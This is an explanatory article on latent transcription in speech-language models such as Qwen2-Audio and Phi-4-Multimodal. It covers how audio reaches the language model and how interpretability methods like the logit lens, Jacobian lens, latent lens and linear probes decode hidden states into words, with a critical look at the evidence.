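# Latent transcription in speech-language models

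## What a speech-language model is, and what it would mean for it to transcribe internally

A speech-language model is a language model that accepts speech as input and answers in text, speech or both. Examples with published weights include Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba, Phi-4-Multimodal from Microsoft, and Ultravox from Fixie.ai. Older voice assistants first transcribe what the user said, then pass the transcript to a program that works on text. A speech-language model takes in the audio and answers without producing a written transcript in between.

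Since 2025, researchers have found that many of the vectors these models compute while taking in audio decode into words, often the words the speaker is saying. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, call this "implicit latent transcription". Latent transcription, for short, means that a model's internal states decode to the words in the audio without the model having written those words out.

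### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-Omni has 151,643 ordinary text tokens, and Phi-4-Multimodal has 200,064. The model looks up each incoming token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the sequence, using the vectors at that position and the ones before it. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-Multimodal has 32 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, so each position has 32 hidden states of that size, one after each layer.

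After the last layer, the output layer scores every entry in the vocabulary against the final hidden state and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

None of this arithmetic depends on where a vector came from. The first layer can take any vector of the right length, so speech is converted into such vectors and fed in there.

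### From waveform to answer

Suppose someone takes two seconds to ask Qwen2-Audio aloud, "What is the capital of France?" *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system processes the question. The software samples the sound 16,000 times a second, producing 32,000 numbers. It converts these into a spectrogram, a record of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 200 columns in total. A speech encoder, a neural network whose starting weights came from OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, turns the columns into vectors. A pooling step then shortens the series to 50 vectors, each standing for about 40 milliseconds. These enter a 7-billion-parameter text model, along with any written instructions, and the model generates its answer one text token at a time.

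Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a general scheme that condenses to one line:

> next text token = Seq( Adp(Enc(speech)), Emb(text) )

Enc is the speech encoder, Emb is the lookup table for text, and Seq is the language model. Adp is the adapter, the trained component that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. It usually outputs fewer vectors than it receives.

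The question about France takes about seven tokens when typed but 50 audio positions when spoken. Each of its six words therefore covers a run of about eight positions, called its word span. Nothing determines in advance which of the eight, if any, will hold "France". The numbers depend on the model. Qwen3-Omni uses one vector per 80 milliseconds. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, whose encoder produces 6.25 vectors a second. At that rate, the whole question would get 12 or 13 vectors, and a short word perhaps only one.

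### Two designs

Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen3-Omni use the design just described, in which an encoder and adapter feed continuous vectors into a text model. Their training relies heavily on transcripts. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), that model's encoder was trained on 20 million hours of audio, 90% of it speech recognition data. Microsoft took Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder from a speech recogniser, then trained the encoder and adapter on about two million hours of speech paired with text while keeping the language model fixed. After that stage, the model could do nothing with speech except transcribe it. Microsoft trained it on other speech tasks, such as answering spoken questions and summarising recordings, in a later stage.

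In Ultravox 0.6, the processor puts a placeholder in the text prompt and replaces it with audio vectors, according to the *Model Card for Ultravox*. Fixie.ai kept the language model's weights fixed and trained the encoder and adapter so that the output probabilities would match those of the text-only model. This training rewards vectors that affect the language model the same way the written words would, so one would expect to find some trace of the words inside it.

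Still, training does not require these models to predict a word at an audio position. In the objective that Chu and colleagues give for Qwen2-Audio, only the text tokens are prediction targets. If a hidden state in the middle of the audio decodes to "France", training did not directly reward the model for representing the word there.

The other design converts speech into discrete units first. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) use the common method in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*. They run the audio through HuBERT, a speech encoder trained on recordings without transcripts, group the resulting vectors into a fixed number of clusters, and replace each vector with its cluster's number. Arora and colleagues note that such units resemble phonetic units and typically carry no meaning of their own. The units share a vocabulary with the text tokens, so one sequence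 can alternate between speech and text. A model trained on such sequences is called an interleaved model.

In *SPIRIT LM*, Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) built an early model that mixes text and speech, using the text model Llama 2 and 501 speech units. Their example of a training sequence has the written words "the cat", then speech units for the spoken words "sat on", then the written words "the mat". Maimon and colleagues produce such sequences from recordings with time-stamped transcripts. They pick stretches averaging about ten words until these make up 30% of the words, turn them into speech units and leave the rest as text. The model learns to predict the next item, whether it is text or a speech unit. A separate program turns units back into sound, so the model can also output speech.

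Interleaved models matter here because no training example requires a transcript. The time-stamped text only determines where to cut, and Sternberg and colleagues, who study models from this family, stress that training never maps a stretch of speech to its own written form. Even so, to get from "the cat" and the units for "sat on" to the written words "the mat", the model needs something in its states that links those units to the written language around them. Nguyen and colleagues interleaved speech and text in the hope of creating this link. A decodable word is therefore more surprising in an interleaved model than in Phi-4-Multimodal, whose speech training began with transcription, but less surprising than the phrase "no transcription training" may suggest. It is also harder to dismiss as a prediction of the next output, because a speech unit in these sequences is usually followed by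 another speech unit.

Developers can combine the designs. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model with both a continuous encoder and a discrete audio tokeniser, each running at 25 steps a second.

### The cascade

The alternative to both designs is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text language model answers from it, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud if the user wants sound. Arora and colleagues call this a strong baseline for many tasks. But the language model receives only the transcript, which leaves out the speaker's identity and emotional state, and the tone that marks a remark as sarcastic. Any recognition error reaches the language model as if the user had said it. Running several systems in a row also takes time. In the *Ultravox* code repository, the developers give speed as their reason for doing without a recogniser and describe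 sensitivity to timing and emotion as something for the future.

Unlike a cascade, a speech-language model in principle has access to the sound itself. If it turns the sound into words early on and works from those, much of that difference may disappear in practice. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, proposes that the two kinds of system should even make the same mistakes on tasks where the transcript contains everything needed.

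### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The model transcribes internally" can mean several things. Billa writes that if the top decoded tokens match words in the transcript, "the model is literally transcribing audio to text internally". A match alone doesn't show that much, which is presumably why Billa runs further tests. It helps to distinguish three claims, called decodability, fidelity and use.

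Decodability is the claim that hidden states at audio positions can be decoded into words. To support it, a decoding method must find the spoken word within its word span much more often than it finds comparable words that nobody said. Sternberg and colleagues, for instance, compare each spoken word with 20 others of similar frequency. The evidence is stronger if several methods with different weaknesses agree.

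Fidelity is the claim that the decoded words amount to a transcript. To test this, a fixed rule must choose the layer, positions and tokens and produce the text before anyone looks at the reference transcript, the correct written version of what was said. Every missing, extra or wrong word then counts as an error. Someone who already has the reference could instead search for each of its words in every layer and at every position of the word's span, and count it as found if it is among the top ten candidates. This does not establish fidelity, because the search depends on already knowing the words.

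Use is the claim that the model computes its answer from the decodable words. Decoding alone cannot establish this, as Sternberg and colleagues say of their own results, so researchers have to intervene on the hidden states. They can remove the directions that linearly predict the text (concept erasure) or copy hidden states from one run of the model into another (activation patching), and see whether the answer changes. For erasure, they also need to delete an equally large random part of the state as a control. If that does as much harm, the experiment shows only that the model is sensitive to deletions of that size.

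Billa adds a useful intermediate test that gives the decoded text to a separate copy of the language model and checks whether it reaches the same answers. If it does, the text was sufficient for the task, though the original model may still have reached its answers another way.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A model could produce a perfect running transcript in its middle layers as a by-product but use other information to answer. Or it could rely entirely on a few decodable keywords, enough to tell a football report from a stock market report, without ever forming a transcript.

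### Rival explanations

At least three other accounts could explain why words come out of the decoder:

- The decoder imposes words on states that hold none, since any vector sent through the output layer will have some token as its top candidate.
- The states hold sound patterns that correlate with words, and a classifier trained on enough examples learns to map the one to the other.
- The states hold meanings or expectations and not the wording, as when, in an example from *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), the user's word "explain" decoded to "why", "how" and "personal".

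More than one of these accounts could be true, since an early layer could hold mostly sound and a later one mostly expectations about what comes next. If the decoder imposes words on the states, that would undermine the claim of decodability. If the states hold meanings, they would still be decodable, but the claim of fidelity would be false.

### Why it matters

Internal transcription matters partly because a model that works in words can lose information about how they were spoken. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models recordings of bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices and asked which emotion the speaker was expressing. From audio alone, the five models they tested this way, among them Qwen3-Omni and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right between 17% and 35% of the time. Uniform guessing would be right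 12.5% of the time, and always naming the most common emotion would be right 16.9% of the time. These results are what one would expect if the models worked from a transcript, but they don't prove it. The encoder might have discarded the emotional information, or the language model might receive it and make little use of it.

The other reason is oversight. A cascade's log shows the text its language model received, but a speech-language model's log can be misleading. In the reference for its Realtime API, a service for building voice agents, OpenAI says that its models take audio natively and that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech. It warns developers that this transcript can differ from what the model understood, so they should rely on it only as an approximation. A voice agent could therefore act on a misheard word while the log shows the correct one.

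In a developer guide from November 2025, OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript, in a second request kept separate from the conversation. This is a partial remedy because it removes the mismatch between two different models, but the second request is a new run with different instructions, so its transcript is not a record of the run that produced the answer. In Qwen3-Omni, one part of the model writes the answer as text and another part speaks it. A safety filter can be applied to the text between these two steps, but that text contains only the answer, not the question.

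Latent transcription is attractive as a check because it would come from the same run that produced the answer. Such a check requires fidelity and use as well as decodability. If fidelity fails, the readout will contain errors the model never made. If use fails, the readout could show the right word while the model bases its answer on something else.

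## How a hidden state is read as words

A hidden state is a list of a few thousand unlabeled numbers. To get words out of it, researchers either compare it with vectors whose words they already know or train a classifier on many states paired with words. Most comparison methods follow the same procedure, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues set out in *LatentLens* (2026). These methods take a list of candidates with a vector for each, score every vector against the hidden state, and return the k candidates with the highest scores. The source of a method's vectors largely determines what it can miss.

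### The logit lens

The logit lens takes its vectors from the model's own output layer. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, for GPT models. Normally the output layer scores the vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens sends a state h from an earlier layer through the same step:

> probability of each token = softmax( W_out · Norm(h) )

Norm first rescales the hidden state. W_out is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the rescaled state, number by number, and adding up the results gives that token's score. Softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

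In an invented example, the state is (7, 5, −1) and the vocabulary has four words. Norm divides the state by its root mean square, √((49 + 25 + 1) / 3) = 5, which gives (1.4, 1.0, −0.2).

| Word | Row of W_out | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | (2, 1, 0) | 3.8 | 69% |
| Paris | (2, 0, 1) | 2.6 | 21% |
| dance | (0, 2, 1) | 1.8 | 9% |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | 1% |

The state decodes to "France". Without Norm, the scores would be five times as large and "France" would get over 99%, so Billa applies the model's final normalisation before reading a middle layer. Norm changes only the confidence in this example, but real models also multiply each number by a learned factor at this step, which can change the ranking.

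Flipping every sign in the state gives (−7, −5, 1), and the top word becomes "the", at 82%. "The" ranks first because the other three rows fit the state worse, even though nothing in the example made this state stand for "the".

The candidates are single tokens, but a longer word may span several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for inspecting language models, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Sternberg and colleagues therefore convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation, and look only for a word's first token. As a result, their test cannot distinguish two words that begin with the same token.

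The output layer normally predicts what comes next, so a token decoded at an audio position may be the word the speaker is saying or a guess at how the sentence continues, and the ranked list doesn't show which. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list.

In an interleaved model, W_out has rows for speech units as well as text tokens. Sternberg and colleagues use both sets of rows for a coarser measurement they call modality mass. They add up the probabilities of all text tokens at each position in a word span and take the highest total across the span, then do the same for speech units. The result shows whether a layer's states point towards text at all, regardless of the word.

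A more basic weakness of the logit lens is that a middle layer may not store a word in the format the output layer expects. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some text models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a learned adjustment for each layer before the output step.

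### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another correction in 2026, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state would change if one nudged each number in the earlier state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the method in two lines:

> J = average of ( change in final state at position t′ / change in earlier state at position t )
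>
> probability of each token = softmax( W_out · Norm(J · h) )

The average runs over many prompts, over positions t, and over positions t′ at or after t. Each layer has its own J. *U-Space* (2026) explains how to estimate J by running unlabelled prompts through the unchanged model and computing the sensitivities backwards from the final states.

The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing, so it reads a middle state as if the remaining layers would pass it on unchanged. Suppose, in the invented example, that an earlier layer holds the state (−1, 5, 7) and the later layers swap the first and third numbers. The logit lens reads "dance", at 78%. The Jacobian lens applies the swap first, gets (7, 5, −1), and reads "France".

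The Jacobian lens is called more faithful mainly because it reads a state by its average effect on the model's later output. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens on Qwen3-Omni as a less computationally demanding substitute and argue that it should, if anything, detect too little. That is plausible when searching for one particular word, but a mismatch in format can also rank a wrong word first, as in the "dance" example.

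The Jacobian lens seems to improve on the logit lens most in early layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on the text model Minerva-7B. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens returns the names of competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, where the logit lens returns nothing related. From 64% of the depth onwards, their outputs are almost indistinguishable.

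The averaging has a cost, though. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. If a feature pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the average is zero and the feature vanishes from the readout, even though it matters every time. They show that the lens's response to a direction v in the hidden state is a product of three terms:

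> response = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1, with ρ_τ high if the effect stays the same across later positions and ρ_c high if it stays the same across contexts. The lens therefore favours content that changes slowly, such as the topic of a document, over features that change from token to token.

That could be a drawback for transcription. A spoken word occupies only a few positions, so a readout weighted towards stable content may show what a sentence is about more clearly than its wording. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that pick out faster changes, which might suit speech better.

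The closest test on audio used recordings of barking dogs rather than speech. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the lens for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 1,000 text prompts and applied it unchanged to the recordings. Their version predicts the state at the second-to-last layer, so they could compare the prediction with the real state there. When they started two layers earlier, the predicted and real states had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction), and their top tokens agreed 98.5% of the time. When they started from early layers, the error was substantial. So far, there is little evidence that a lens estimated from text is reliable on audio in the early layers, where it is supposed to improve most on the logit lens.

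### Nearest input embedding

The output layer is a poor match for vectors that have only just left the adapter. A natural alternative is to compare them with the input embeddings, the vectors that the lookup table assigns to typed tokens. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, do this for three models, including Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. For an adapter output q, they choose the token j that maximises

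> cos( q − m, E_j − m )

where E_j is the token's input embedding and m is the mean of all the embeddings. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Subtracting the mean matters when the embeddings share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

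Ògúnrèmí and colleagues align the adapter's outputs with the words in a time-stamped transcript and compare each word with the tokens nearest to the corresponding outputs. This method accounts for at most half of the words, even when they count translations, related words and similar sounds as matches. The remaining words may still be encoded, because the adapter only has to produce vectors that the language model can use, and those need not resemble the vectors for typed tokens. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues think the outputs probably encode more than this comparison reveals, so they add trained classifiers.

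### The latent lens

In a text-only run, a word's vector starts as its input embedding and changes from layer to layer as the model adds information from the surrounding words. The latent lens compares hidden states with these later vectors. Krojer and colleagues developed it for models that take images. They ran almost three million image captions through each language model, stored the state of every token at eight layers, and looked for the stored states most similar to the state at an image position. Each match includes the caption it came from. For example, one image patch matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

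GPT-5 then judged whether the candidates fitted the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image positions had a fitting description under the latent lens, against 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's agreement with human annotators was substantial but far from perfect. Image patches are not spoken words, and fitting an image is a looser standard than matching a transcript. Still, the gap between the methods is a good reason not to conclude that a state holds no language just because the logit lens finds no fitting words.

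Sternberg and colleagues adapt the method to speech. They collect many occurrences of each word from ordinary text, run them through the speech-language model, and average the word's states at each layer:

> r(word, layer) = mean of the word's hidden states at that layer, over all collected occurrences
>
> score(word) = cos( h, r(word, layer) )

The word with the highest score is the top candidate for the audio position. If the model has processed "France" in sentences about wine, football and elections, averaging the hidden states for "France" cancels much of what is specific to each sentence and keeps what the occurrences share.

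The average also merges different senses of a word, so the two meanings of "bank" share one vector that may represent neither well. Because this version compares states only within the same layer, it can miss a word whose audio representation matches its text representation from a later layer. Krojer and colleagues found such an offset for images. Image states at the input and in early layers most resembled text states from the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16. Their original method can detect this offset because it compares states across layers.

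The list of candidates also limits the reading, because a word outside it can never come up. Sternberg and colleagues' list contains the words in their test set and a random selection of other words.

Natural language autoencoders describe a hidden state in free-form English. One modified copy of a model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The descriptions can contain false claims, a problem that Bazzani and Mossing try to reduce in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). There appears to be no published application of the method to audio.

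### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its own vectors. The researcher keeps the model fixed, collects hidden states whose words are known, and trains a classifier of the form

> probability of each word = softmax( A · h + b )

The probe resembles the logit lens, but its A and b are trained to predict the right labels, whereas the logit lens uses the model's own W_out. Sternberg and colleagues train two probes for each layer, one for the current word and one for the next. The possible labels are the 10,000 most common tokens plus every word in the test. They train the probes on five million audio positions from recorded speech. A probe for vectors as long as Phi-4-Multimodal's would have about 31 million adjustable weights.

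Billa uses a linear classifier as a probe to spell out words. At each audio position, called a frame here, it assigns probabilities to the characters. Training it is difficult because a transcript gives the letters in order but not when each one occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from speech recognition, deals with this by adding a blank symbol and collapsing the output, first merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the eight frames "F r r a n – c e" collapse to "France". A double letter needs a blank between its two copies, or they would merge.

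Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

> P(text) = sum, over all sequences that collapse to the text, of the product of their frame probabilities

Training raises this total for the correct transcript. Billa scores the output as 1 minus the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the reference transcript.

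The probe processes each frame separately, so it cannot correct a letter from its neighbours. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026), which applies the same kind of probe to images, describes it as having "zero sequence-modeling capacity by design". The probe therefore cannot supply the spelling of a word, but the language model can, because each of its hidden states draws on everything earlier in the sequence.

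CTC also needs at least one frame per character. The two-second question "What is the capital of France" has 29 characters, counting spaces. Qwen2-Audio represents it with 50 frames, which is enough, but Qwen3-Omni uses only 25, so a CTC probe could not spell out the question even if the hidden states represented every word perfectly. A low score may therefore be due to the frame rate rather than a lack of text in the hidden states.

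Billa's bag-of-characters probe avoids the alignment problem by predicting only how often each character occurs. It cannot tell "listen" from "silent".

One weakness of all these probes is that they can recover information the model never uses. For example, if one number in the hidden state tracked the pitch of the speaker's voice but every later layer multiplied it by zero, a probe could read the pitch perfectly even though changing that number would never change the answer. A probe is trained only to match the labels, so its training doesn't check what later layers do with the same information.

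Billa could still predict loudness well, and pitch partly, from Ultravox's last layers. But removing the directions that carry loudness and pitch lowered the model's accuracy at recognising emotions in television dialogue by only about three percentage points.

A word probe trained on five million examples may also learn to map sounds to words itself. The logit lens has no such training, so a match there means that the state already points towards the word's row in the output layer, which is better evidence of a text-like format. A linear probe's failure does not show that a word is absent, because the state might encode it in a way that no linear classifier can read.

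### From many positions to one score

Each method produces a ranked list for every audio position in every layer. To say how many words a model's states contain, one has to reduce these lists to a verdict for each word. Sternberg and colleagues use cumulative Recall@k:

> Recall@k up to layer L = (1/|D|) · Σ over words w in D of 1[ y_w is in the top k at some position i in S(w) and some layer ℓ ≤ L ]

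D is the set of spoken words in the test, |D| is the number of words in it, S(w) is the word span of w, and y_w is the token to find. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Recall@10 up to layer 20 is the share of words whose token appears among the top ten candidates anywhere in the span, in any layer up to the twentieth.

A spoken word needs a rule like this because its positions differ in what they encode. At the first position of "kingdom", most of the sound is still to come, and the model has no access to later audio. By the last position, the hidden states may already indicate the next word.

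Suppose "France" covers eight positions and its token is in the top ten only at the sixth and seventh. A rule that accepts any position counts the word as found. A rule that looks only at the last position counts it as missed, and one that averages over positions gives it a quarter of a point. For one model, Sternberg and colleagues report a Recall@10 of about 62% when any position will do and 34% when only the last one counts.

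The any-position rule misses few readable words, but it can also count chance matches. The median span in the tests is six positions, so across 28 layers there are 168 lists of ten candidates in which the right token can appear, sometimes by luck. The search therefore also needs comparison words. The score can't fall as L increases, because a word that appears briefly in layer 12 still counts at layer 28. A rising curve therefore shows when words first become readable, but measuring how long they stay readable requires the recall of each layer separately.

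Scores from different methods are also hard to compare. The logit lens ranks a word against the whole vocabulary, the latent lens against only the chosen list, and the probe against about 10,000 tokens. Higher recall for the probe could come from its training, the shorter list, or both.

Fan and colleagues use a looser rule, taking a word's best rank across all audio positions and a band of middle layers. In the clips they examined, only 4% to 30% of positions showed the relevant concept, so averaging would have hidden it. Their rule needs no word timings, so it also works for sounds such as a dog barking and for ideas that nobody put into words. But it cannot show that a word became readable at the moment someone said it.

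## What the language model receives from the speech encoder

If the speech encoder already supplies words, then finding words inside the language model shows only that the model kept them. In a design like Qwen2-Audio's, the sound passes through dozens of encoder layers before it reaches the language model, and those layers often come from a speech recogniser. Their output could range from a record of sounds to something close to a finished transcript.

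### Words inside a recogniser's encoder

Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser with a 32-layer encoder that turns sound into vectors and a 32-layer decoder that writes text from them. People usually assume that the encoder deals with sound and the decoder with language. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio.

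Researchers synthesised recordings of words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, then trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder states to distinguish between two categories. Averaged over 66 pairs of categories, accuracy was highest at the last encoder layer, at 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common categories. A word's sound is a poor guide to whether it names a fruit, so the late layers must hold some information about the word's identity or meaning. If the same words appeared in both training and testing, the probe could have learned the category of each word separately, and word identity would be enough to explain the result.

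The encoder also keeps information that a transcript omits. Probes predicted the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy and which of four accents the speaker had with 97.0% accuracy.

In another experiment, Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which the speaker says an unlikely word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then disrupted one component at a time by mixing in its activations from a recording of white noise. Disrupting encoder components restored the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors and 171 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. The researchers conclude that expectations about wording already arise in the encoder.

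That may be right, but the test is easy to pass. The counts for encoder and decoder overlap, so a sentence apparently counted as restored if disrupting any one of many components fixed it. With that many attempts, some fixes would happen by chance. Estimating how many would require knowing how often the same disruptions spoil a word the model had right.

The most direct evidence on transcription comes from skipping the encoder's upper layers and passing an earlier layer's states to the decoder. Whisper's lower layers mostly produced empty output or stray punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the text sometimes began like the recording and then diverged from it. For example, when one speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The next few layers tended to repeat text in loops, and only the last two produced fluent, correct transcripts.

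In Qwen2-Audio, the last five encoder layers reliably gave accurate transcripts. Earlier layers produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages, probably because that sentence occurs in a collection of emotional speech used for training.

The encoder's last layers therefore contain the information needed for a transcript. That information may not be stored as text, because Whisper's decoder and Qwen2-Audio's language model each do a good deal of processing to turn it into text. The failures at lower layers don't show that those layers lack words, since the component that writes the text normally receives only the final layer's output.

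### How Qwen2-Audio joins sound to text

Published descriptions of Qwen2-Audio differ on how the encoder connects to the language model. Billa describes cross-attention, while Ògúnrèmí and colleagues describe a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least two layers. In a cross-attention design, which Whisper uses, the text positions draw information from the encoder's vectors through extra attention steps, and the audio has no positions of its own in the text sequence. If Qwen2-Audio worked that way, its language model would have no hidden states at audio positions to decode.

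The technical report by Chu and colleagues doesn't settle this. It gives only the training objective, which fits either design.

The code that runs the released model does settle it. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, reserves one placeholder in the input sequence for each audio vector. It passes the encoder's output through a single linear layer and puts the results in those places:

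> adapter output = W · (encoder output) + b

There is no cross-attention between the encoder and the language model, and the adapter is simpler than an MLP. Hugging Face's *Qwen2Audio* documentation mentions "cross-attention blocks", but the passage is about caching and looks like standard wording shared with other models.

According to the same documentation, the encoder's vectors have a length of 1,280. The language model's vectors have a length of 4,096, according to a settings file for a modified copy of the model hosted on Hugging Face. W therefore has about 5.2 million weights, in a system with 8.2 billion. W converts each 40-millisecond vector separately, so it cannot combine neighbouring sounds into a word. Any word that is readable at the language model's input must therefore come from the encoder.

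Accounts also differ on which parts Alibaba trained. Chu and colleagues list the parameters of both the encoder and the language model as trainable. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues treat the language model as fixed, while Glazer and colleagues treat the encoder as fixed. Chu and colleagues developed the model, so they are the best authority on this. If they did train the encoder, its output may have adapted to the language model's format, and findings about Whisper's original encoder may not apply.

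Papers disagree about which language model Qwen2-Audio uses. Chu and colleagues identify it as Qwen-7B, Billa identifies it as Qwen2-7B, as do Ògúnrèmí and colleagues, and Glazer and colleagues identify it as Qwen2.5-7B. This affects Billa's comparison of Qwen2-Audio with a cascade, because the cascade uses Qwen2-7B and is meant to have the same language model as Qwen2-Audio.

### What the adapter's output resembles

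The nearest-token comparison by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues covers Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and SALMONN. SALMONN is an earlier speech-language model built on the text model Vicuna. Its adapter is a Q-Former, a network in which a fixed set of learned queries collects information from each window of sound.

| | SALMONN | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech encoder | Whisper Large v2, plus one for general audio | Started from Whisper Large v3 | Microsoft's own |
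| Adapter | Q-Former | Linear layer | MLP |
| Sound per output | 340 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms |

A phone, a single speech sound, usually lasts longer than 40 milliseconds, so one Qwen2-Audio output covers only part of a phone. One SALMONN output covers three or four phones.

The recordings consist of 1,000 utterances in each of 12 languages: English, French, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Yorùbá, Turkish, Dutch, Romanian, Thai, Korean and Tamil. Whisper covers all 12, but SALMONN's own training covers only two of them, English and Chinese.

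The researchers apply four checks, in order, to each spoken word and its nearest tokens:

1. Transcription: a token matches the spoken word exactly.
2. Translation: a token matches the word's translation into one of the three languages most common among the nearest tokens.
3. Related meaning: a separate set of multilingual word vectors gives the token and the word a cosine similarity of at least about 0.54.
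4. Sound-alike spelling: the tokens, pronounced one after another, contain enough of the word's phones in the right order.

A word gets the label of the first check it passes. One of their examples is the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi", meaning "he died in Osaka on Tuesday":

| Spoken word | English | Nearest tokens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| il | he | a Russian fragment, "him" | related meaning (0.68) |
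| est | no separate word | "him" | unclear (0.17) |
| mort | died | "him", "died" | translation |
| à | in | "died" | unclear (0.07) |
| osaka | Osaka | an unidentified token, "cal" | unclear (0.14, 0.12) |
| mardi | Tuesday | "Sunday" | related meaning (0.74) |

Three of the six words pass, though none of the three is a correct transcription. "Sunday" counts as a success for "Tuesday" because days of the week have similar word vectors, but in a transcript it would be an error, and a serious one if the user were booking a flight. So a word can count as deciphered by this method and still be wrong. However, "Sunday" is only the nearest entry in the vocabulary, and the vector may contain enough information for the language model to identify the day as Tuesday.

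Across the full set of recordings, more than 90% of the nearest tokens in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal are English, even when the speech isn't. In Qwen2-Audio, many are English and a substantial share are Chinese. Some of this could reflect the models' vocabularies, because a vocabulary with more English entries has more possible English neighbours. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues don't compare their figures with the mix of languages in each vocabulary.

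SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which have Whisper-based encoders, tend to give English translations and related meanings, including for languages absent from SALMONN's own training. Qwen2-Audio also gives exact transcriptions more often than SALMONN. Phi-4-Multimodal tends to give pieces of English that sound like the speech. For the French word "possible", its tokens include "es", "PO", "ce" and "base".

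Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder's training explains the difference. OpenAI trained Whisper both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, whereas Microsoft trained its encoder only to transcribe. Training a network to translate Hindi speech into English favors representations of what the words mean, while the representations in a network trained only to transcribe can stay closer to the sound.

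This is plausible and fits with the word categories that Glazer and colleagues found in Whisper's late layers. But there are only three models, and they also differ in their adapters, language models and how much audio each output covers. A proper test would train the same encoder with and without translation and keep everything else the same.

### How many matches could be chance

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues report no chance baseline for any of the four checks. This matters most for the sound-alike spelling check, which is the easiest to pass by chance because it allows a word's phones to be scattered across several tokens with other sounds in between.

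The researchers illustrate the check with "vivez", French for "live". Qwen2-Audio's nine nearest tokens for it include the Chinese words for "text", "million" and "warehousing", along with "v", "Ave", "v", "ue" and "es". They find two of the word's four phones in order and count it as a match. The caption sets the threshold at half of the phones or more, but the main text requires more than half, which this example doesn't meet.

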